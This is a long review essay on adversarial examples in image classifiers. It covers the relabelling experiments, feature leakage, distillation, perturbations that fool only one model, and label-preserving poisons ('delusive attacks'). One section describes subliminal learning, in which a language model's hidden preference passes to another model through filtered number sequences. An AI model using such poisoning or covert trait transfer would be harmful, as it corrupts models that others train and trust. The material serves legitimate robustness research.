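Suppose one coordinate averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, narrower coordinate averages ±0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier's weights are then 1 and 125, and a point at the centre of its class scores 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. Moving the narrow coordinate by 0.1 in the wrong direction lowers the score by 12.5 and changes the prediction, while the same move in the wide coordinate lowers it by only 0.1. The classifier is right to rely more on the narrow coordinate, which is the better guide to the class.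 It is fragile because the attacker's limit on distance is the same in every direction, while the classifier's score depends on distance relative to the spread of the data. In this model, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data spread equally in all directions.

Robust training, by contrast, learns the correct centres but behaves as if the data were more spread out than they are. If Σ is the true covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances) and I the identity matrix, the learned covariance for small budgets is

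$$\Sigma_{\text{robust}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma+c\,I+\sqrt{c\,\Sigma+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^{2}}$$

where c is a positive number that grows with the budget. With c = 0.01, the variance of the wide coordinate rises by only 2%, but that of the narrow one rises about thirtyfold. The weights become roughly 0.98 and 4.1. A point at the centre of its class now scores about 1.19, and an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 can lower this by only 0.42.

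In the Gaussian model, the classifier reaches the best solution for the data directly. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) studies which features a small convolutional network learns during training when either robust or fragile features would be enough to classify the data. Each artificial image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like the ears of a cat, and most contain a weak feature that looks like noise, such as a faint texture. Li and Li assume that the weak features have the larger total when the strength in each patch is raised to a certain power and the results are added up.

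The network's response to a weak signal grows with the cube of the signal's strength, so early in training each feature's weight grows at a rate that depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches. In one simulation, an image has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust feature, so the non-robust feature's weight grows faster. Once that weight is large enough to classify the training images, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish, so the robust feature's weight stops growing while it is still small.

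Li and Li prove that the resulting network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no accuracy under attack. The attack in the proof replaces the true class's weak feature in the non-robust patches with that of another class, and it doesn't need access to the trained network. In adversarial training, the non-robust feature also grows first, but then the attack cancels it and it stops growing. The robust feature keeps growing and eventually dominates.

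The theorem covers ordinary training on correct labels, but the same reasoning suggests why a fixed-target set could work. A relabelled image would have the strong feature of its old class in a few patches and the weak feature of its new class in many, and the network would learn the weak one first. How far this applies to photographs depends on the assumption about feature strengths, which the authors build into their data. They found a similar pattern in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). During ordinary training, these networks were better at classifying images rebuilt from a standard model's features than images rebuilt from a robust model's.

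### Why the perturbations are enough to learn from

Even if the crafting model relies on fragile features, it's not obvious that a perturbation of one image should contain enough information to teach them to another model. Kumano and colleagues prove that it can in the simple case introduced earlier, with two classes, one hidden layer and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. They also assume that training runs for an unlimited time in infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, the trained network makes the same decisions as a linear classifier whose weights are a sum of the training images. An attack on that classifier with an ℓ2 budget adds the following perturbation to image n:

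$$\eta_n=\varepsilon\,t_n\,\frac{\sum_k\mu_k\,y_k\,x_k}{\left\lVert\sum_k\mu_k\,y_k\,x_k\right\rVert}$$

The perturbation is built from a weighted sum of all the training images x_k, with positive weights μ_k, which adds images whose true label y_k is +1 and subtracts those whose label is −1. The images don't cancel one another because they are nearly at right angles. Every image gets this same pattern, added if its target t_n is +1 and subtracted if it is −1.

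The trained new network is also a weighted sum of its training images, each multiplied by its label. Multiplying η_n by t_n removes the sign, since t_n² = 1, so all the perturbations contribute the same pattern with the same sign. Together they produce the second term in the earlier formula for the new model's decision, which is why that term is a multiple of the crafting model's decision function.

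The main theorem states that, with random targets and enough images and pixels, the new network agrees with the old one on a test image with probability at least 99.99%. The exceptions are test images that strongly resemble a few training images but don't weakly resemble many. For these, the wrong label on a similar training image can outweigh the perturbations. Ordinary test sets contain few such images.

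Kumano and colleagues can drop this exception when the perturbations are added to random noise instead of photographs. They show that, with enough dimensions and noise images, the new network can correctly classify all of the crafting model's training images without having seen any of them. In one experiment with artificial images of 10,000 values each, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images correctly classified 99% of the original training data. A network trained on noise without perturbations classified 50% correctly, and one trained on only 100 perturbed images classified 65% correctly.

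In that experiment, however, the "original" images were random noise with random labels, so the crafting model had no general pattern to learn and could only have memorised the labels. The new network still recovered those labels from the perturbations. So the theorem is about how perturbations pass on the crafting model's decisions, whatever those decisions are based on. It explains how perturbations can transmit useful features if the crafting model has learned some, but it doesn't show that the model has learned any.

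The theorem's conditions are also strict. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can't satisfy its requirement, because a space with 3,072 dimensions has room for at most 3,072 directions at right angles to one another. The theory is weakest for the reversed-label experiment, which provides the strongest evidence, because reversed labels need the extra assumption about non-robust features mentioned earlier.

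The later proof by Kumano and colleagues for wide networks removes the condition on the images and the limits on training time and perturbation size. The perturbation comes from a single ordinary gradient step on the network itself. Because the hidden layer is very wide, the parameters stay close to their random starting values throughout training, and almost every hidden unit responds to a given image the same way at the end as at the start. This makes the network simple enough to analyse.

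The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of pixels or the training time increases. The weights now differ from one perturbed image to another, and training images that are similar to the perturbed one count for more. The two networks agree on a test image, with high probability, if three conditions hold:

- A simplified formula for the old network's output is far enough from zero on that image.
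- A simplified formula for the new network's output is also far enough from zero.
- The two formulas have the same sign.

The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so Kumano and colleagues also give another condition under which it is guaranteed to hold. This depends on how consistently the test image resembles one class and differs from the other. If the image resembles about half of the training images in the wrong way, the guarantee may fail. More pixels always help to meet the first two conditions, while larger perturbations, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

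The required width grows at least with the square of the number of pixel values, which for CIFAR-10 is more than nine million before any other factors. This is probably far more than necessary, since a width of about 100 was enough in tests on artificial data with 100 dimensions. The theory also covers only two layers, which is a more serious limitation. The features it finds in the perturbations are blends of raw training images, whereas deep networks build more complex features over many layers. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their results and the networks used in practice.

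### How far simple models can be trusted

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives a reason for caution about simple models in general. The task is to separate two Gaussian classes with means of +μ and −μ in every coordinate, using a linear classifier adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget ε larger than μ. Such an attack can move a typical point past the midpoint between the classes, so almost all the training data look mislabelled, but the classifier can still learn the task perfectly.

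The reason is the size of the training steps. A weight is correct as long as it is positive. With learning rate η, an average step raises a negative weight by η(μ + ε) but lowers a positive one by only η(ε − μ). In one of Hayes's examples, with μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, a weight that starts just above zero falls by 0.25, rises by 1.25, and then takes four more steps to return to its starting value. It is positive at five of the six points in this cycle, so training that stops at a random point will probably leave it with the right sign. With 100 coordinates, classifiers trained with budgets of up to four times μ reached perfect clean accuracy after about ten passes through the data.

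This differs from the relabelling experiments because the labels stay the same and the perturbations are huge and constantly recomputed. But it shows that a model can succeed on data that look mislabelled without learning any non-robust feature from the perturbations. The effect also disappeared on real images. When Hayes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, its clean accuracy never rose above chance level, 10%. Hayes warns against assuming that robustness results on simple data will carry over to other datasets. The warning also applies to the theory of learning from perturbations, since Kumano and colleagues illustrate their theorem for wide networks with two similar Gaussian classes.

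## Could leakage, distillation or plain error explain the result instead?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the relabelling experiments, with replies from the original group. Three of the comments address why the new models can classify real images. Goh suspected that robust features had leaked into the training sets. Eric Wallace argued that the new models were copying the crafting model. Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are errors of a single model and contain nothing for another model to learn.

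### Leakage of robust features

Under random targets, a robust feature can gain a correlation of about 0.1 with the labels, which can be enough for a classifier to learn it and do well on clean images. In the earlier example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the attack leaves a cat at 1.1 or 0.9 and a dog at −0.9 or −1.1, depending on the target. The rule "positive means cat" then fits only half of the training labels. A linear classifier trained on this feature still gives it a positive weight, because images labelled "cat" have a slightly higher average than images labelled "dog". On clean images the feature is +1 or −1, and the classifier gets every one right.

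In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a model could learn in this way. Goh trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and took its ten weighted sums of pixel values, one per class, as the features. Because these features are linear, one can calculate exactly how much an attack can damage them. Each stays useful for its class under any ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.25, and for at least 80% of test images, no perturbation within that radius changes the robust model's prediction. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled sets, using only these ten features of each image.

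The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set after training on the random-target set, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. Guessing gives 10%, so robust features raised accuracy with random targets and lowered it with fixed ones.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%. That total matches the Restricted ImageNet score of 87.9%, but Goh's features come from CIFAR-10, where the network trained on the random-target set scored 63.3%. Leakage looks more serious against the CIFAR-10 total, where it could account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the accuracies of two different models aren't additive. The test shows what a model could learn from these robust features, but the network may have learned something else. Goh also calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because features from a robust deep network might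 leak more than linear ones.

The fixed-target result is slightly less secure than it looks, because Goh guarantees the features' robustness only up to 0.25, half the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used to make the sets. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't rule out that their attack reversed some of these features. The below-chance score suggests that it mostly did not. The control sets made with a robust crafting model also suggest this, because deep networks trained on them scored close to Goh's two figures even though they could learn any feature.

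Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection and cite the fixed-target set in response. They still conclude from the random-target set that PGD changes real features of the data and that a model can learn from labels that mean nothing to a person. Neither conclusion depends on the features being non-robust. Goh agrees that the fixed-target result is better supported, and finds it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the accuracy there.

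### Copying the crafting model

The labels in the relabelled sets look wrong to a person, but they are what the crafting model predicts for the perturbed images. A new model trained on them might therefore just be learning to copy the crafting model, which would be indirect distillation. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that this can happen without any perturbations.

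Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% clean accuracy. Wallace used this weak model to label all 50,000 training images and discarded those it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on these photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set, six percentage points more than Ilyas and colleagues got from the fixed-target set.

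This works because the weak model's mistakes follow a pattern. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse in a field "frog". A new model trained on this picture and label learns to associate green with "frog", which is wrong for the horse but helps it recognize real frogs.

In another experiment, Wallace trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, used it to label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, and trained a second network only on those pictures and labels. The labels make no sense to a person (a dress is labelled "8", for instance), yet the second network classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Its accuracy was 94.5% when Wallace first rescaled the clothing pictures so that their pixel values had the same average and spread as those of the digits.

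Wallace also made a tiny version of the relabelling experiment, with 32 random points in a square, each randomly assigned one of two labels. A small network memorised all 32 labels. Wallace then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate, until the network changed its predictions, and trained a new network on the moved points with the changed labels. The new network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would get 16 on average, and a network unaffected by the small movements would get fewer, because every label in its training data was the opposite of the original.

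Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiments are a special case of learning from a model's errors, and that this learning does not require the perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that distillation could mean two things here. If it means copying the crafting model's parameters, it can't explain their results, because the effect also appears in new models with other architectures, which have no matching parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had also got the same results across architectures for the robust dataset and its comparison set. If distillation means learning to use the same features as the crafting model, Engstrom and colleagues say it just restates their own hypothesis. They add that ordinary training could be described as distilling features from the people who labelled the images.

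The reply is right on the most important question, whether the copied patterns help with new images. In the 32-point example, the first network could only memorise random labels, and Wallace tested the second network on those same points. So a model can pass on decisions that reflect no real pattern. But the CIFAR-10 test images were new to both the crafting model and the new model, and copying memorised labels would not help classify them. Whatever the new model learned from the crafting model must therefore also work on unseen photographs.

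Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that a model's labels are enough to reconstruct a deep network. For a linear classifier with d inputs, d + 1 labelled points are enough, but a deep network can fit any labels on a whole training set, so many different networks are consistent with the same labels. Engstrom and colleagues also cite a failed attempt by other researchers to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Their argument carries less weight because it concerns what the labels guarantee. Training tends to find similar solutions among the many that fit, and Wallace's clothing pictures were enough to recover most of a digit classifier.

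### House numbers labelled by a CIFAR-10 model

Fowl and colleagues later tested how much accuracy on CIFAR-10 a network can gain from another model's labels alone. They labeled photographs of house numbers from SVHN with the classes their CIFAR-10 crafting model predicted. They trained five kinds of network on these pictures and, separately, on adversarial CIFAR-10 images with the crafting model's labels. The table gives the networks' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

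| New model | House numbers labelled by the crafting model | Relabelled adversarial CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 31.1% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.3% | 78.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 34.2% | 74.3% |

Distillation through unrelated pictures works to some extent, since all five networks scored at least three times chance without seeing any CIFAR-10 images. But they scored 37 to 49 percentage points higher when trained on the adversarial images. Fowl and colleagues take this to mean that the adversarial images contain useful features of CIFAR-10 and not just information about the crafting model's decision boundaries.

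The comparison is imperfect because the two training sets differ in their photographs as well as their perturbations, and any CIFAR-10 photograph probably carries CIFAR-10 features better than a house number does. The attack was also untargeted, so it could push each image towards whichever class the image already resembled. In that case the visible content would help to predict the new label, much as in Wallace's set of natural mistakes. The 79% for the ResNet-18 is therefore not comparable with the 43.7% from the original fixed-target set, where the visible content lowers the new model's accuracy.

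A further experiment by Fowl and colleagues avoids this problem. They made a fixed-target set in which each class moves three places along CIFAR-10's numbering, so every image labelled "cat" is a perturbed picture of an airplane. They then removed all the pictures of cats and trained a network on the rest. The network could still recognise ordinary cats. Airplanes don't look like cats, so the network most likely learned this from the perturbations rather than from a resemblance between the two classes.

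The same network could not recognise frogs. All the images labelled "frog" were perturbed pictures of cats, and these had been removed from the training set. The network tended to call frogs "truck" instead, which was the label on the perturbed frog pictures it was trained on. So it had learned from both the perturbations and the visible content.

### Subliminal learning and shared starting points

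Language models show a similar effect, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. A "teacher" model with a preference for some animal writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference, even after researchers filter out every mention of the animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that this worked in the original experiments when teacher and student started from the same parameters, but not when they were initialised independently. If the relabelling experiments worked the same way, their results would depend on a match between two particular networks, and useful features would not be needed to explain them.

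The effect also exists in image classifiers. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, gave a small network ten class scores and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits by training only on the class scores. The student learned only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and never saw a digit, a label or a class score. It still classified 75.16% of digits correctly when both started from the same parameters, but only 9.52%, about chance, when they started from different ones.

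A simplified version of their argument shows why the starting point matters. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's parameters during its training, and J the table of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the parameters. If the changes are small and the student starts where the teacher started, their extra outputs differ by JΔ_T. One gradient step of size η to close this gap changes the student's parameters by Δ_S:

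$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

The student's step can therefore never point away from the teacher's. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on the digit task, the student's step also lowers the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged. If the two models start from different random weights, the gap between their outputs also reflects that difference, and the guarantee no longer holds.

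Distillation, in the sense of moving one network's parameters towards another's, can't be the main cause of the relabelling results. The new models started from fresh random parameters, and some had a different design from the crafting model, so they should have scored near chance if this were the mechanism.

Later work has found that subliminal learning does not strictly need a shared starting point, though the findings conflict. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), who also used MNIST, concluded in *Learning Through Noise* that teacher and student need compatible output layers but not closely matched starting parameters. Giving the student entirely new starting parameters changes its output layer too, which may be why the student of Li and colleagues learned nothing.

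Tang and colleagues found some transfer between language models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures. When students trained on number sequences, this transfer was usually much weaker than when teacher and student came from the same model. In their Pythia models, 97% of same-model students beat every control student, with a median rise in the preference of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19% beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The gap between same-model and other pairs was not consistent when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities.

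Two other tests used larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two families of language models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a little transfer from Qwen to Llama, another family. After training on numbers written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama model named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Another copy of Qwen trained on such numbers did so in 57% to 80% of its answers.

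Number sequences thus seem to transmit mostly what is particular to one model, while relabelled images transmit a great deal between models. In the house-number comparison, all five networks scored between 74% and 79% on adversarial images made with a ResNet-18. One likely reason for the difference is that image classifiers trained on the same photographs rely on many of the same patterns, whereas researchers had added the preference for cats to only one model.

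### Perturbations that fool only one model

Nakkiran's comment points out that the perturbed images could serve as a poison. Nakkiran also made adversarial examples that other models can't learn from. Ordinary PGD, by contrast, follows the gradient towards the target class, which tends to add real features of that class. For example, airplanes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that pushes a dog towards "airplane" may make the picture slightly bluer. Other classifiers also associate blue with airplanes, so the change can fool them, or they can learn from it.

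To remove such features, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting parameters. The attack then lowers the following loss, where f is the model under attack, f_1 to f_10 are the other models, t is the target class and y the true class:

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

The first term is low when f predicts the target, and the second is low when the ten other models still predict the true class. Making a dog bluer lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack has to search for a change that affects only f.

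Nakkiran tested these perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. Nakkiran then built fixed-target sets with both kinds of attack, trained new models on them, and scored the models against both the true classes and the shifted labels. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2, and the ℓ2 budget was five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Attack | Fools the attacked model | Fools an unrelated model | After training on the set: true class | After training on the set: shifted label |
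|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With ten other models, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| With ten other models, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The attack still fools its own model almost every time but rarely fools the unrelated one. A new model trained on these images learns only the visible content, so it usually gives ordinary test images the shifted label.

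Engstrom and colleagues use this result against Wallace. The labels in Nakkiran's set agree with the attacked model's predictions about 99% of the time, just as in an ordinary fixed-target set, yet the new model recovers none of the attacked model's behaviour on real images. Labels that match a model's predictions are therefore not enough to transfer its behaviour. A defender of the distillation account could answer that a new model can only pick up patterns it can learn. But those are the patterns that separately trained networks share, and if they also help with real photographs, the two accounts no longer differ.

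Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD fit the original group's account less well. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a small amount of non-robust features, a model trained on the fixed-target set would still rely mainly on the visible content. In their own test, the new model predicted the true class far more often than the shifted label. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, the model predicted the true class 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%. Nakkiran used a smaller network, 10 attack steps instead of 100 and a different kind of perturbation budget, and any of these could explain the difference. Networks therefore don't always rely more on the perturbations than on the visible content. The 23.7% is still strong evidence that the model learned something from the perturbations, because the score was only 2.5% when they contained nothing it could learn.

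Nakkiran's black and white squares, described earlier, are a second example of bugs. Engstrom and colleagues welcome the example but note that the same networks stay robust on the squares when there are no wrong labels to overfit, so here too the data affect how vulnerable a model becomes.

Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are abundant too. Ilyas et al. agree, despite the title of their 2019 paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". They maintain, however, that fixing the bugs will not eliminate adversarial vulnerability, because ordinary attacks can also exploit patterns that models use to classify images correctly.

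### Telling the two kinds apart

If both kinds exist, it matters how common each is. Crawford and colleagues measured this in 2026, one adversarial example at a time. For each model they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting parameters and averaged the copies' predicted probabilities, written f̃ below. They then compared this average for the original image x and the perturbed image x_adv:

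$$JS_{\Delta}=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\ \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[JS\left(\tilde f(x_1),\ \tilde f(x_2)\right)\right]}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The denominator is the average JS distance over pairs of clean images, with x_1 from the original class and x_2 from the class the attack reached. A value of 1 means that, for the copies, the perturbation changed the image about as much as replacing it with a real image of the other class. A value near 0 means the perturbation made almost no difference to the copies. Crawford and colleagues call an example with a value near 0 an adversarial bug.

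They attacked a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and counted only the attacks that changed the model's prediction.

| ℓ∞ budget | Model's accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a value below 0.01 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With the smallest budget, most successful attacks hardly affected the other copies, but at 8/255 almost none were like this. This is probably because exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than exploiting a feature, but PGD exploits features once the budget is large enough. For an adversarially trained model, the same shift happened at a larger budget, with 36.6% of successful attacks still below 0.10 at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

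The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to small changes in the image. Crawford and colleagues made one group with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's method, at a budget of 16/255, then applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The ordinary examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those made with Nakkiran's method, which returned to their original class 85.7% of the time. The perturbations from Nakkiran's method appear to rely on a narrow irregularity in one model, so a slight change to the image usually undoes their effect.

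Changing the training method can remove much of one weakness and leave the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. With this method, the share of successful attacks below 0.01 at the smallest budget fell from 23.1% to 0.5%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter the features that the copies share stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This is better evidence for two separate weaknesses than the measure alone, which would give a range of values in any case.

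The measure assumes that a pattern is a feature of the data if other copies of the same network respond to it. It would therefore count a useful pattern that only one copy had learned as a bug, and a flaw that all the copies share as a feature. Crawford and colleagues expect the measure to fail where separate training runs give very different models, and they think bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale.

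### Which explanation fits which training set

Leakage remains a partial explanation for the random-target set. Robust features can account for some of the 63.3% accuracy, and nobody has measured an upper limit on their share. The set still shows that models can learn from labels that look random, but its accuracy is a poor estimate of how much non-robust features contribute.

Leakage does not explain the result on the fixed-target set, because robust features lower the score there. Copying of parameters does not explain it either, since new models with other designs also learn from the set. Distillation of features remains possible, and it is compatible with the original account because the copied features have to work on photographs that neither model has seen. Plain error could not explain the accuracy of the models trained on the set, but it could explain some of the perturbations in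 it. It may not explain many of them, since the budget of 0.5 is larger than the average of 0.38 that Crawford and colleagues needed to alter shared features in a similar network.

Plain error best explains the result for the datasets made with Nakkiran's method. Their perturbations exploit weaknesses of one network, and a new model trained on the images learns almost nothing beyond their visible content.

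## What follows if the perturbed images keep their original labels?

In an addendum to the August 2019 comment, Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target experiment also shows how to make a poison. The attack still pushes every picture of a deer towards "dog", but the picture keeps the label "deer". A new model that learns from the perturbations will associate dog patterns with the label "deer" and then classify ordinary dogs as deer.

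### The relabelling argument

Class names mean nothing to a training program, which only sees ten output positions. Suppose we train a network, then swap the names "cat" and "dog" in all the labels and train again. The new network should be the old one with those two outputs swapped. If A(S) is the classifier that training produces from a labelled set S, and π is any renaming of the classes, then

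$$A(\pi S)=\pi\,A(S)$$

This holds exactly if both runs use the same batches and each output keeps its starting weights when it is renamed. Every gradient is then the same, except that it belongs to a differently named output. With fresh random starting weights, the two sides agree on average over many runs, because programs normally draw all outputs' starting weights from the same distribution.

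The poisoned set contains the same images as the fixed-target set, with every label moved back by one place. Let h_fixed and h_kept be the classifiers trained on the two sets, with the classes numbered from 0 to 9. For an unmodified test image x with true class y,

$$h_{\text{kept}}(x)=h_{\text{fixed}}(x)-1 \pmod{10}$$

$$\Pr\left[h_{\text{kept}}(x)=y-1\right]=\Pr\left[h_{\text{fixed}}(x)=y\right],\qquad \Pr\left[h_{\text{kept}}(x)=y\right]=\Pr\left[h_{\text{fixed}}(x)=y+1\right]$$

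Three conditions have to hold before the 2019 scores carry over to the poison:

- The attacker perturbs every image. If half of the images stayed clean, the matching relabelled set would contain clean pictures with the next class's label, and nobody trained on such a set in 2019.
- Each class has one target, and no two classes share a target. If the attacker pushed both cats and dogs towards "frog", the relabelled set would call both of them "frog", and no renaming could separate them again.
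- Training treats all labels alike. This fails if the victim gives some classes more weight in the loss, for example, or starts from a network that already knows the ten classes.

The predictions also assume that the victim trains the same way as the original group, and victims who train differently could do better or worse. Ilyas and colleagues trained their fixed-target model with settings from a grid search and without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), which most people use on CIFAR-10. A victim with a few clean images could also search for settings that make the model rely more on the visible content.

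### The predicted accuracies

Nakkiran used the argument to predict that the poisoned model would give the shifted label 43.7% of the time, classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer. The argument also implies a clean accuracy for the poisoned model, though Nakkiran did not calculate it. The poisoned model is right about a test image whenever the fixed-target model would have given the next class. This happened 16.2% of the time in the shifted-label test, so that is the predicted clean accuracy.

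The same inference works for every other fixed-target set scored both ways. Except for the 43.7%, the figures below are inferences from the published scores, not predictions from either source.

| Perturbations | Budget | Predicted clean accuracy | Predicted share of images given the previous class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard crafting model | ℓ2, 0.5 | 16.2% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust crafting model | ℓ2, 0.5 | 65.5% | 5.8% |
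| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.4% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | ℓ2, 2.5 | 27.3% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferable | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferable | ℓ2, 2.5 | 70.8% | 2.8% |

A clean accuracy of 16.2% would be a severe loss from such small perturbations. The feature account predicts that perturbations from a robust model, or ones that don't transfer, make much weaker poisons, so experiments could show it to be wrong. If adversarial images harmed training merely because they are unusual, there would be no obvious reason for the harm to depend on whether the perturbations transfer.

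But even the non-transferable perturbations should lower accuracy somewhat. The predicted 75.9% is nearly twenty points below the usual 95%, and the shift towards the previous class can't explain the drop. One possible reason is that Nakkiran's attack also lowers ten other models' loss on the true class. This may exaggerate the fragile features of that class, and a new model that relies on the exaggerated versions would do worse on ordinary images.

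Nakkiran expected the poison to work for any rearrangement of the classes, not just a shift by one. To make a victim model confuse cats and dogs, an attacker would perturb cat images towards "dog" and dog images towards "cat", and keep the original labels. The 43.7% figure doesn't apply to this case, because the 2019 experiment only perturbed each class towards the next one in the list, and some pairs of classes may be easier to confuse than others.

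The argument also implies that the poisoned model learned as much about real images as the fixed-target model did. Anyone who knows the shift can move each of the poisoned model's predictions forward by one class and get a classifier with 43.7% accuracy.

### The two-coordinate example with the labels kept

In the earlier example, u equals the label y 90% of the time and v is always 0.05y. The attack still moves a point at (1, 0.05) to (0.9, −0.05), but now the point keeps its label, +1, so v is always −0.05y in the poisoned data. A model that learns from v associates negative values with class +1 and so scores 0% on clean points, while a model that learns from u still scores 90%.

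With the labels reversed, the scores were 100% for v and 10% for u. When there are only two classes, moving back by one class swaps the labels, so each score must become 100% minus its original value.

In the poisoned data, u predicts the label correctly on 90% of points, and v with its sign flipped does so on all of them. The damage therefore depends on how training weights the two coordinates. Take a linear classifier that predicts the sign of au − bv, where a and b are positive. Its clean accuracy is 90% when b is less than 20a and 0% when b is larger. Its accuracy on the poisoned data stays at 90% until b reaches 22a, then rises to 100%. A classifier of this kind can't fit all the poisoned points without getting every clean point wrong. If the victim held out some of the poisoned data for validation, accuracy on it would never fall as b grew relative to a.

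### A version with many weak features

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analyse a similar example with many fragile coordinates. They call this kind of poison a delusive attack, a term from a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song. Each point has one strong coordinate, with mean y, and d weak coordinates, each with mean ηy, where η is small. Every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, just enough to change each weak mean from ηy to −ηy. The attack leaves the strong coordinate and the labels unchanged.

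The best possible classifier for the poisoned data subtracts the weak coordinates when it should add them. Its clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-d\eta^{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^{2}}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The accuracy falls below 50% when dη² is greater than 1, which is the point at which the weak coordinates together provide more evidence than the strong one. No single weak coordinate matters much, so the poison needs a large number of them.

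Tao and colleagues also consider the opposite perturbation, which pushes every weak coordinate further towards its own class, from ηy to 3ηy. They call this a hypocritical perturbation. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, had studied such perturbations as a way to make a bad model pass its tests. The poisoned classifier now relies too heavily on the weak coordinates, though it does at least read them the right way round. Its clean accuracy is

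$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+3d\eta^{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{1+9d\eta^{2}}}\right)$$

For σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the values Tao and colleagues use as an illustration, the formulas give these clean accuracies:

| Number of weak coordinates | Trained on clean data | Weak coordinates reversed | Weak coordinates exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| 30,000 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 97.1% |

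They prove that reversal and exaggeration both do harm, and that reversal always does more. In this model, exaggeration can never push accuracy below chance. The relabelling argument doesn't cover this kind of poison, because the perturbations contain no features of a wrong class.

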